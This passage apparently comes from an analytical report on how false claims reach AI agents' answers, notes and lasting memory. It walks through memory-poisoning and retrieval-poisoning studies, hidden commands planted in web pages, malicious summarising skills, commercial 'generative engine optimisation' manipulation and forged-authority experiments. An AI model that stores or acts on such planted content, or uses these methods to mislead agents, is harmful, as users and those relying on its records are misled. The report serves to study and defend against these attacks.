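The neat split between the levels partly reflects the method, because Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real flaws partly by observing which claims the model adopted. Near-universal adoption at level 3 is therefore to some extent true by definition. In some tests, they also withheld correct write-ups to give the planted one an "information monopoly". In those tests, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each adopted the false claim in all nine practice challenges. With moderate competition from other sources, adoption fell but did not disappear. The contrast between old and new flaws is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the labels,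 though it rests on only ten cases.

The same levels apply to notes made from web pages. If a heat pump's data sheet is among the raw sources, an agent can check an article against it (level 1). If a manufacturer claims that a heat pump needs no electricity, a model that knows some physics can reject the claim (level 2). But if an article gives a minimum temperature for a heat pump launched last month, the agent may have nothing to check it against (level 3). This is the situation in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof, where everything the agent can read is the same whether the claim is true or false.

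People keep these knowledge bases largely to keep up with things too recent or specialised for the model to know, so many of the claims they most want recorded will be at level 3.

### One document per question

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, tested how often a single planted document could make a model using retrieval-augmented generation give a false answer. Each document presented a false answer to one question as a recent correction of the accepted answer. The researchers tested four small models on 100 questions from each of three standard collections. The models gave the planted answer to between 61 and 91 per cent of the questions. As in the other experiments, the documents stated plain falsehoods and the models gave one-off answers.

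These rates are high for so little text, but the test made the planted documents easy to find. For Natural Questions, the collection with the highest success rates, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 of about 2.7 million genuine passages. They added all 100 planted documents to the same index, so nearly half of what the system could find was false. The system retrieved at least one planted document for every question, though not necessarily the one written for that question.

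The results for MS-MARCO, another of the collections, are more informative about acceptance. The index held 9,139 genuine passages, and searches returned a planted document for 66 per cent of the questions. The models gave the planted answer to 61 to 63 per cent of all questions. If they gave that answer only when they saw a planted document, they accepted the falsehood in at least 92 per cent of those cases (0.61 ÷ 0.66).

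So a well-matched false document nearly always misled small models once they had it. The experiment doesn't show how often such a document would surface on the open web. Lu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the exact question, and each of their figures comes from a single run.

### The fitness tracker that did not exist

On March 15, 2026, the annual consumer-rights show on China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that AI chatbots had recommended a fitness tracker that didn't exist, the Apollo-9. An operator had used a program called Liqing to publish fake expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback about it. Two chatbots, which the broadcast didn't name, then ranked it among the best health trackers. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, relays this account from the *South China Morning Post*.

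According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider staged the case as a demonstration for CCTV's reporters, and within three days several platforms were recommending the tracker without prompting. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) puts the number of fake articles at just over ten. ByteDance said that such systems had not affected its Doubao chatbot, and Alibaba said they had not affected its Qwen model's reasoning. The Star reports that most chatbots soon identified the tracker as fake, but some users still got the recommendation a day after the broadcast.

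The Apollo-9's advertised features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". A current language model surely knows enough physics to find these claims odd, which would put them at level 2, yet the chatbots repeated them. Evidently, a model can repeat a claim it knows enough to refute if it doesn't apply that knowledge.

Repetition may have helped too. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a report on the contest over AI recommendations, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology explains that a model is more likely to present a statement as a consensus when the statement appears often, in a tidy format and from what look like many sources. In the demonstration, one operator produced all of those sources.

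The show also exposed a real trade, which its practitioners call generative engine optimisation (GEO), the counterpart of search engine optimisation. Much of GEO is legitimate, such as rewriting accurate product information so that a model can use it easily. China Media Project gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for a three-month subscription, and one provider told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in a year. According to The Star, a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package. The provider had AI write articles and posted them through thousands of accounts, and during that period several assistants put the company at the top of their recommendations.

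In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had continued and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Providers show clients the results of a campaign by asking the chatbots the same question before and after it. Pentzek (2026) reports in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that China has since issued voluntary standards for GEO that cover contracts, pricing, measurement and manipulation.

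### Subreddits under pressure

On Reddit, volunteer moderators are often the first to notice planted content. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that r/biohackers, a forum on supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said sellers were posting there to influence AI answers. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) adds that members can still discuss these subjects in weekly group threads.

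One moderator gave 404 Media an example. Someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After other members had replied, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post. That suspicion is informed but unproven, and the example shows how closely this kind of advertising resembles an ordinary conversation.

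When moderators remove such a post, they reduce the exposure of every agent that would have read it. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. Neither measure helps when a real person writes a short, friendly and false recommendation.

A personal website has no moderators. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an entirely made-up article that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through live search, since companies don't retrain their models that quickly.

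### How common is commercial exploitation?

Caixin Global describes the risk from GEO abuse as growing sharply, but the available numbers are poor. The Star cites a market research firm's estimate that China's GEO industry reached almost 35 billion yuan in 2025, while Jungco cites research that puts it at about 250 million yuan that year. The first figure is 140 times the second, so the estimates must cover different things, and neither separates false content from honest marketing.

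These cases also concern answers that chatbots gave on the spot. The evidence that companies exploit agents' lasting memory is much thinner. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security firm Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads a false statement about a travel company, saves it and recommends the company a month later when a flight is cancelled. TechRadar also covers MINJA, an attack that used ordinary-looking queries to plant records in agents' memories and succeeded in more than 95 per cent of laboratory attempts. Researchers who studied health-record agents in January 2026 pointed out that MINJA was tested under idealised conditions and that realistic deployments remain understudied.

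The best evidence that companies want to influence agents' memory is the promotional prompts that Microsoft found behind summary buttons, but those were hidden instructions rather than false claims. None of these sources documents a case in which an agent copied a company's false claim from a web page into its notes and later made a bad decision because of it.

It is therefore reasonable to think that such exploitation is still rare. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence for this, because a false note looks like any other and hardly anyone is checking. But it isn't evidence of hidden damage either.

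Companies can also get false claims into agents' memories unintentionally. When a business pays for false reviews to influence chatbots, the reviews go on public pages, where an agent compiling a knowledge base may read them too. The boiler manufacturer's articles could enter someone's notes on heating even if neither the manufacturer nor its GEO provider knew that LLM wikis existed.

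## How a false claim is rewritten as a note

An agent that accepts a claim from a web page rarely copies it word for word. It selects a few statements and shortens them, often dropping hedges such as "may" or "reportedly" that show how sure the writer was. It also merges statements from different people or documents and rewrites them in its own style, so a manufacturer's sales talk and a laboratory's measurement end up in the same neutral prose.

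Users want most of the shortening that agents do, because a note as long as the page would save them no time. But the words an agent cuts as padding are often the ones a reader would need to judge the claim.

### A three-day wait before harvest

Suppose a user keeps a knowledge base on growing tomatoes and asks the agent to ingest a page about Brantivel, a pesticide invented for this example. The true waiting time between spraying and harvest is 14 days. The page says that greenhouse growers "increasingly report" that three days are enough, and it claims that the ministry's guidance agrees. The agent's note reads "wait 3 days (ministry guidance)".

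| Step | The claim after this step | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| **The page** | Greenhouse growers "increasingly report" that three days are enough, and the ministry's guidance agrees | Nothing yet, though the page names neither the growers nor the document |
| **Select** | Growers increasingly report that three days are enough, and the ministry agrees | The greenhouse setting |
| **Drop the hedge** | Three days are enough, and the ministry agrees | The sign that this is hearsay |
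| **Merge the sources** | Three days are enough, according to the ministry | The growers, who were the page's only evidence |
| **Change the voice** | Wait 3 days (ministry guidance) | The page, which was the agent's only source for both statements |

The page's statement about growers may be true, since growers can report something that is wrong. Without "increasingly report", it becomes a false statement about the pesticide. The statement about the ministry was already false, but on the page it only backed up the growers' reports, while in the note it is the only support for the three-day figure.

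A longer note could have been accurate: "One web page claims that growers find three days enough and that ministry guidance agrees. It names no document." This would prompt a careful reader to look up the guidance, while the short version gives the reader a reason not to check. If the agent follows the Hermes rules, the wiki page will still list the saved article among its raw files, but the words in brackets point the reader to the ministry instead.

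### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often summaries broaden a claim. They collected ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and medical articles, 4,900 in all, and looked for three changes. A model might drop a quantity, so that a result about 60 per cent of patients becomes a result about patients. It might change the past tense to the present, so that a drug that "reduced" pain now "reduces" it. Or it might turn a finding into advice, as the agent did when it wrote "wait 3 days".

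Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were 26 to 73 percentage points more likely than the original texts to contain a broad conclusion. Claude models did best, with differences between −1 and 20 points. For medical articles that experts had also summarised for a journal's digest, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.

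Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as their standard and did not judge whether the broader claim was justified. Some of these changes would do no harm. Peters told Live Science (*AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*) that a generalisation can look harmless or even helpful until the reader notices that the meaning has changed.

Models may broaden claims because they rate broad claims as more convincing. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated unqualified general statements more highly than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such statements for science reporting, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. This fits the pattern in the summaries but doesn't prove that the preference causes the broadening.

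The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer ones still overstate. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven research systems for *smoothing*, which they define as drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. They extracted the main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support, and another for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model weighed both sets of evidence and scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

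In every set of questions, at least 22 per cent of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers count as materially misleading. The share was 25 to 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. One likely cause is that agents don't read enough. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited.

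These were one-off reports with no planted falsehoods. An agent ingesting a single page at least opens it and has fewer sources to reconcile. But when the agent updates an existing wiki page, it has to fit the new claim into text drawn from other sources, which is the kind of synthesis Singha Roy and colleagues tested.

### From rumour to dated fact

Hedges also disappear when software writes to an agent's lasting memory. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract and store facts from conversations. Kwon gave them five hedged versions of a casual remark that someone called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote all five as confident statements with a date. A third system, which stored each remark verbatim, kept the hedges. Kwon then ran mem0 with four language models, and each removed the hedge from at least four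 of the five remarks.

In an example from Kwon's *FACTWASH* (2026), Mem0 received a rumour that Alice had administrator access after a reorganisation, and stored the claim that she had been promoted "around late July or early August 2026". The rumour contained no date, and the invented one makes the entry look like a personnel record.

How often a note loses a qualification depends on the source material. Kwon examined 20 misleading memory entries made from conversations full of hearsay, and 11 of them had lost a hedge, a source or something similar. Of 29 misleading entries made from business emails, only two had, and the other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, one entry said that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, but the email's sender had only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report. These proportions are rough, because Kwon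 labelled the entries alone and, on a second pass over 40 of them, gave the same label 70 per cent of the time. Forum threads and product reviews are probably more like the hearsay, and data sheets more like the emails.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, studied how a memory can be wrong even when its facts are right. They checked 400 unedited memory entries against the conversations behind them and found that about a fifth lacked adequate support, even after a wider search of the earlier conversation. In one case, the history mentioned that Sharon Brown hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, that she had a supportive social network. The memory entry described her as "actively building" the academy with that network's support. The pesticide note similarly connects a waiting time to a ministry.

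Checking each claim separately tends to miss unsupported connections between claims. When Liu and Zhao had a Qwen model check the claims in a memory this way, it caught only 16.5 per cent of the unsupported connections.

Each time an agent rewrites a claim, it may change the meaning. In Liu and Zhao's tests with a Gemma model, after the first extraction 8.4 per cent of entries misstated when something happened, and by the fourth round of rewriting 69.7 per cent did. The share that misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8 to 78.1 per cent. Liu and Zhao caution that other conditions also varied between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. Still, an agent that revises a wiki page with each new source rewrites its own earlier text in much the same way.

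### Why hedges go first

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, argues that designers tune memory systems for short entries and correct retrieval, and both goals reward dropping words that don't contain the answer. The words "increasingly report" look like mere phrasing because, unlike "three days", they don't answer a question about Brantivel.

The hedges on public pages may be especially likely to be lost because many are informal. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos and found that conversational hedges tended to disappear. More formal expressions of doubt became more common in some conditions, but not enough to make up for the loss.

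Kwon tested whether a different format would help preserve doubt, by writing the doubt about each of 60 claims either as a remark in brackets or as a separate labelled field for certainty. A model then compressed the notes to a very tight word limit. The labelled field was clearly better, though Claude Haiku 4.5 still preserved the doubt in only 30.3 per cent of cases with it, compared with 14.4 per cent with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 per cent. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help.

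Keeping a source's hedges can help only if it has some, and a page that states flatly that three days are enough has none. Kwon therefore describes careful note-writing as hygiene, not as a defence against someone who can write a confident lie.

### Who said it?

Dash and colleagues point out that a model can't reliably tell which part of its context window a statement came from, so it may give an outsider's claim the same weight as the user's.

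Citations don't solve the problem. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes research agents that attach valid-looking references to claims the cited documents don't support. The agents also keep no record of which passage led to which claim.

Agents also often cite the wrong passage for a claim that the source supports. In Liu and Zhao's two collections, the cited passages did not support 42.5 and 51 per cent of the memory entries, but about 60 per cent of those entries were supported elsewhere in the conversation. A bad citation is therefore weak evidence that a note is false, and an agent that deleted every badly cited note would lose many good ones.

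Some memory designs preserve one kind of qualification and lose another. In a small test, Kwon gave Zep, which stores memories as a graph of linked facts, statements about twelve people. Zep never turned "probably" into a flat fact, but it dropped the source of an attributed claim in all twelve cases and turned rumours into facts in eleven. It kept the original message alongside the new fact, so someone who checked the message could still find the doubt.

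These losses matter because models respond to how confident a note sounds. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon had five models decide who should get access to computer systems, using a memory that falsely described Alice as an administrator. When the memory stated this as fact, the models granted every request that an administrator could make. Changing it to "probably an admin" sharply reduced the wrong decisions, and the two Claude models made none.

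"Reportedly" worked much less well. When the memory used it, four of the five models granted just as much access as they did after a flat assertion. So an agent could mark the claim in the pesticide note as hearsay, as in "growers reportedly find three days enough", and a later session might still act on it. The scenarios were artificial, with the memory as the only evidence, and newer models may do better. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tested, almost always discounted hearsay.

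Rewriting can also make a planted claim harder to find. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared planted material placed directly in memory with the same material after a memory system had rewritten it. Later searches found the material 93.1 per cent of the time when it was placed directly, but 77.9 per cent of the time after rewriting, because the systems had removed some of the wording that matched the questions.

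### Four ways to write to memory

So far the agent has already decided to write a note. Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which that decision comes about:

- **Explicit command.** Some text tells the agent to store a particular statement, and the agent stores it. This is how a user normally saves something, but an agent may also obey a command hidden in a web page.
- **Standing policy.** The agent's permanent instructions tell it to save whatever meets some criterion. It judges everything it reads against that criterion while it works on other tasks.
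- **Compression of a long session.** When the context window fills up or the session ends, the agent condenses what has happened and keeps the summary.
- **Experience turned into procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent writes down the steps as a skill that it can reuse, which exposes it to planted procedures.

Plain false content normally enters the knowledge base because the agent judges it worth keeping. Ingesting a page into a wiki is a mixed case, because the user gives the command to write but the agent chooses the content.

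A standing policy is often vague. Dash and colleagues quote the kind of wording OpenClaw used, which tells the agent to save relevant or important information. The claim about Brantivel is plainly relevant to someone who grows tomatoes, and it would be important if it were true. Such a policy tests a claim's subject, not its accuracy. The agents that Dash and colleagues examined typically made no further check between deciding to save something and saving it.

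A narrower rule, such as saving waiting times only from a product's official label, would let in fewer false claims. But the agent would also ignore an accurate warning on a growers' forum, and the user would have to decide in advance which sources matter for each subject.

When an agent compresses a long session, it has to guess what mattered, and repetition is a sensible clue. If a user mentions a deadline five times, the summary should include it. But repetition misleads the agent when one person has written the same claim in five places, because the instructions for compression typically don't require it to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Those copies add no evidence for the claim, whereas five independent measurements of a waiting time, for example, would be good evidence.

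Dash and colleagues tested this with documents that repeated a planted message at least three times in different words. OpenClaw stored the message in 45.10 per cent of cases and Hermes in 85.17 per cent. Some versions of the message were commands, so these rates don't isolate the effect of repeating a plain falsehood.

### What MPBench measured

The tests come from MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases that Dash and colleagues built. Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent works on an ordinary task, such as handling email or browsing the web, and comes across planted content. The researchers then use a judge model to decide whether any entry in the agent's memory has the same meaning as the planted statement. In the second, a user asks about a related matter, and the researchers look for signs of the planted statement in the agent's answer or actions.

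Six hundred of the cases used plain false claims with no command. Some were about the world, such as a made-up company policy, and others were about the user, such as a preference the user had never expressed. The remaining cases used hidden commands, repetition, invented records of past tasks or planted procedures. Hermes and OpenClaw ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with their default memory settings.

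The results for plain false facts were:

| | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored the false fact** | 64.50% | 8.33% |
| **Later behaviour reflected it, counting only stored cases** | 42.12% | 5.93% |
| **Stored it and later reflected it, out of all cases** | about 27% | about 0.5% |

The last row is the product of the other two. For Hermes this is 0.6450 × 0.4212 = 0.272, or about 163 of 600 cases. For OpenClaw it is 0.0833 × 0.0593 = 0.005, or about three of 600. OpenClaw's later-behaviour rate is based on only about 50 stored facts, so a few different outcomes would have changed it considerably.

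Hermes was about eight times as likely as the other agent to store a false fact, and about seven times as likely to reflect it later once stored. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Dash and colleagues attribute the higher storage rate to Hermes's more permissive policy. Hermes also compresses its memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters, which gives it more chances to write.

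The later difference comes from how the two agents retrieve saved memory. Hermes loads it into its permanent instructions at the start of every session, so the false fact is already there when the user asks a question. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, has to call a search tool first. MPBench doesn't distinguish an agent that never looked up the false fact from one that found it and ignored it, so much of OpenClaw's apparent resistance may be a failure to search its memory, which would make it miss true notes too.

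In this benchmark, hidden commands were a more effective attack than plain false facts, although Hermes stored the false facts more often. Hermes stored only 42.67 per cent of the commands, but 86.33 per cent of those it stored affected its later behaviour. Commands therefore succeeded in about 37 per cent of all cases, against 27 per cent for false facts. On OpenClaw, the totals were about 8 per cent for commands and 0.5 per cent for false facts.

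### From MPBench to a wiki

It is hard to predict from MPBench's rates what would happen to the pesticide page. In the web, email and Slack cases, MPBench supplied the planted content as a block of labelled text instead of having the agent fetch it. It also told the agent to treat the text as untrusted outside data, which should have made the agent more careful than it would be with an ordinary page. But a claim in a short block has less genuine material around it than one in a long article, so the agent may have been more likely to pick it out.

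The choice of falsehoods may matter too. The planted statements were meant for purposes such as stealing passwords or skipping security checks. A model might reject these and still accept a wrong waiting time for a pesticide. Dash and colleagues tested only GPT-OSS-120B, which is weaker than the best current models.

The most important difference is that they tested Hermes's built-in memory and not its wiki. The built-in memory is a small store that the agent fills while doing other things and rereads in full. A user who asks for a wiki ingest has already told the agent to write, so the agent will probably store a false claim more than 64.50 per cent of the time if the claim is central to the page. It is harder to predict whether the agent will use the claim later, because it opens only the wiki pages that look relevant. It would very probably open the Brantivel note to answer a question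 about when to pick the tomatoes, but it might never do so in a session about something else.

### Slanted comments in an agent's memory

*MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027), released in August 2026 ahead of its conference, tested opinions instead of false facts. The researchers wrote 7,000 comments for a simulated social network, basing them on public Reddit discussions and slanting each comment for or against a topic. OpenClaw summarised the network's discussions for its user and kept some of the comments in its lasting memory. The user later asked for help with something related to the topic, and a judge model rated whether the answer leaned the same way as the comments.

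With six smaller models, at least 96 per cent of answers leaned that way. GPT-5.5 reached 91 per cent in two of the four kinds of task, and some of the slant also carried over in the other two.

The comments contained no instructions, but the user first had to install a summarising skill, an add-on for the agent, that the attacker had supplied. The skill's instructions determined which comments the agent kept and how it recorded them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often an agent would save slanted comments by its own judgement or with an honest skill, only that slanted entries in memory can strongly influence later answers.

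That influence is far greater than the 5.93 per cent that Dash and colleagues found for stored false facts on the same agent. But the tasks differ, and it is easier to bias an answer about a disputed topic than to make an agent follow a false security policy. Accounts of OpenClaw also differ. Seo and colleagues describe its memory as part of the permanent instructions, loaded without a search, which would make it work more like Hermes in MPBench.

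A slanted comment is also harder to check than a waiting time, because it is an opinion, while a waiting time is printed on the product label. But an agent that summarizes fifty comments as "most people oppose the plan" makes a factual claim about public opinion, and that claim is false if one person wrote most of the comments.

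## False claims credited to real or invented authorities

A *forged attribution* credits a claim to a person, organization or document that did not make it. The pesticide note, for example, named a ministry as the source of a waiting time that the ministry had never recommended. The claim and its attribution need separate checks, because a heat pump may work at minus 25 degrees even if the laboratory named as the source never tested it.

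### Four forms of forged attribution

Suppose a note reads "works at −25 °C (Norvik Laboratory)", and no laboratory of that name ever published the figure. The same words could have got into the note in four ways:

| Form | What happened | What the reader of the note sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misreported authority** | A dealer's page credits −25 to a real laboratory, whose report gives −15 | A real laboratory's name, perhaps with a link to the dealer | Reading the laboratory's own report |
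| **Impersonated authority** | Someone made a fake report with the real laboratory's name and logo | A real laboratory's name and a link to a report that gives −25 | Looking for the report on the laboratory's own website, or asking the laboratory |
| **Invented authority** | Someone built a website for a laboratory that doesn't exist | An official-sounding name and a link to a page that gives −25 | Looking for evidence of the laboratory that it didn't publish itself, such as an official register or earlier work |
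| **Dropped page** | The agent read only the dealer's page but cited the laboratory | A real laboratory's name and no sign of the dealer | Comparing the note with the saved copy of the page |

The forms can combine. If the dealer misreports the laboratory and the agent then leaves out the dealer, the reader loses the best clue that the figure is second-hand. Omitting the dealer's page is a fault even when the laboratory did publish the figure, because the agent never checked and was right only by luck.

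*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) classifies such errors in research systems where several agents pass text to one another. One of its labels, "insufficient citations", applies when an agent writes a sentence but leaves out citations that were in the supporting text.

False articles often mix real and invented authorities. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models for 5,880 misleading articles, half invented and half altered from genuine reports. The invented articles often cited real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, but made-up experts and press contacts. Someone who looked up only the institution would find nothing wrong. The altered articles tended to keep the original attributions, and a reader wouldVnotice the subtlest changes only by comparing the article directly with the original.

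A judge model also rated how credible each article's sources looked. This rating was only weakly related to whether a fact-checking agent could find support for the article's claims. The study did not test what agents would write in their notes after reading the articles.

### The 6 Nimmt! world champion

The blogger Ron Stoner created a fake authority for a false claim and described the results in April 2026. The claim concerned 6 Nimmt!, a real card game from 1994 that, as far as Stoner knows, has no world championship. Stoner registered a domain named after the game for about $12 and posted one press release there, written by a language model. According to the release, Stoner had won the world title in Munich in January 2025 against players from more than twenty countries. Stoner then added a paragraph about the victory to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only the press release,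 and the whole job took about 20 minutes.

Stoner later asked several AI systems who the 6 Nimmt! world champion was, and reports that "multiple frontier LLMs" repeated the invented title. The article shows their answers in screenshots, but its text doesn't name the systems or give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The press release and the Wikipedia paragraph were plain falsehoods, and the systems gave one-off answers.

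The hot-dog ranking that Schneier discusses also relied on an invented authority, a championship in South Dakota. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search repeated the ranking, but Claude did not.

Stoner deliberately chose a niche topic. A search for the champion returned perhaps ten meaningful sources, by Stoner's estimate, and nobody writes about the absence of a championship. The experiment provides little evidence about claims that conflict with well-known facts.

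Someone with an established audience may not need Wikipedia to get AI systems to repeat an invented claim. In SEJeff's *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, a Hacker News discussion of the experiment, the programmer Simon Willison recalls naming a whale "Teresa T" in September 2024 with only a blog entry and a video caption. For a few weeks, AI systems with web search confidently gave that as the whale's name. Willison's blog already had many readers, so an unknown website might not have had the same effect.

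The Wikipedia paragraph stayed up for more than a year, and Stoner also warns that models trained on copies of Wikipedia from that period may have learned the false title. Stoner did not test this.

### Circular sourcing

The Wikipedia paragraph was based only on the press release, which was itself unfounded, yet the two looked like separate sources that agreed. In *circular sourcing*, the apparent confirmations of a claim lead back to the claim itself.

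In 2008, long before AI search, an American student added a sentence to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying the animal was also called a "Brazilian aardvark". The student had made the name up and cited no source. Other publications repeated it, and the Wikipedia article later cited a 2010 *Daily Telegraph* story as evidence for the name, although the newspaper had probably got it from Wikipedia. *The New Yorker* covered the case in 2014.

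The student meant it as a joke, and everyone else may have acted in good faith. The citation was accurate, since the newspaper did use the name. Wikipedia's edit history reveals the circular sourcing, because it shows the name in the article two years before the newspaper printed it.

Pages can also seem to confirm one another even when none cites another. According to IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026), an internet hoax misled DuckDuckGo's AI in June 2026. The blogger onyxdigital writes in *The correction runs on a different clock* that the AI told users Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, after combining a Reddit hoax, a fabricated local news site and a genuine report of a rabies death in Ohio. The genuine report was independent of the hoax but had nothing to do with either man.

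### How much three copies are worth

Suppose a claim about a new heat pump starts at odds of 1 to 4, which is a 20 per cent chance of being true. Suppose also that a source is four times as likely to publish the claim if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent source then multiplies the odds by 4. For three such sources:

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent.

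Now suppose that two of the three pages copied the other one. They would have repeated its claim whether it was true or false, so each multiplies the odds by 1:

1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50 per cent, the same as the original page would have given by itself. An agent that mistook the copies for independent sources would expect to be wrong in about one in 17 such cases, but it would be wrong in half of them.

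The calculation for three sources assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one source published it doesn't change the probability that another will. This assumption nearly holds for two laboratories that each test the heat pump, but it fails if they borrow the same faulty thermometer, or if the sources are two dealers who read the same brochure.

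Many real cases fall between fully independent pages and pure copies. Suppose an independent source publishes the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so that it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. If a second page has a 50 per cent chance of having copied the first, it will carry the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. That page multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 instead of 4. Starting from odds of 1/4, one original source and two such pages bring the odds to 1/4 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69 per cent.

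An agent could estimate how independent its sources are by following each page's citations back and counting all the pages that end at the same origin as one source. Stoner treats parallel phrasing as a sign of copying and distrusts a recent Wikipedia passage whose only citation leads to a newly registered site. Shared mistakes, a common owner and the order of publication are also useful clues. A page with its own measurements or photographs is more likely to be independent.

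All of these clues can mislead. Two honest pages may match because both quote the product label, and a reworded copy may look original. An agent that can't tell whether similar pages are independent could count them as one source until it finds evidence that they are separate. It would then underrate some true claims that have several independent sources.

Even 50 per cent is too high for a planted claim. Stoner would have published the press release regardless of who had won, so its factor should have been 1, not 4. With that factor, the heat pump claim would stay at 20 per cent however many copies the agent found.

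### Repetition and rank

Language models don't reliably give less weight to copied claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each credited to a fictional source. When each conflicting fact had one source, the models generally chose facts from governments over facts from newspapers, and facts from newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users.

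The researchers then set a government source against a social media user and showed the user's table of facts twice. Every model now favoured the user's version, although the repetition added no new source. When a single table instead credited the same facts to two different users, the models still favoured the government. Repeating the text therefore affected the models' choices more than adding a second user did.

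Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it. For one small model, extra training combined with a similar instruction removed up to 79.2 per cent of it. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, and most are far weaker than current agents. The study tested only one-off answers, but it gives some reason to record a claim once in a wiki, with a list of its sources, instead of repeating it on several pages.

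### How an authoritative label sways a model

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a short note that credited a wrong answer to a "verified source". The note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of initially correct answers in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the five open-weight models, a suggestion changed the fewest answers when it was hedged and the most when it was labeled "verified." The note offered no evidence in either case.

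Most of the models also followed the verified source more often than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Developers already train models not to agree too readily with users, but this training may not help against wrong sources. In three open-weight models, Kumar and Chopra removed the pattern of internal activity associated with endorsement by a source, which cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the pattern for endorsement by a user cut that agreement by at most 11 points.

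Other studies found that models defer more to higher-ranking authorities. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. The models accepted wrong answers more often, and with more confidence, when the person endorsing them had more expertise. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found the same pattern in three small models answering medical questions. A late stage of processing overwrote the correct answer, and step-by-step reasoning only partly restored it.

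All three studies tested plain false claims in one-off answers, without a live agent. But their prompts resemble a shortened note, in which a label such as "ministry guidance" may be all that remains of the evidence. An agent that reads such a note in a later session is in much the same position as the models in these tests.

These results seem to conflict with Zhang's remark that models treat a Reddit comment almost the same as an article on a government website. Different tasks may explain this. The models Schuster and colleagues tested had to choose between two labelled sources that disagreed, whereas Zhang's experiment had no source contradicting the existence of the invented products.

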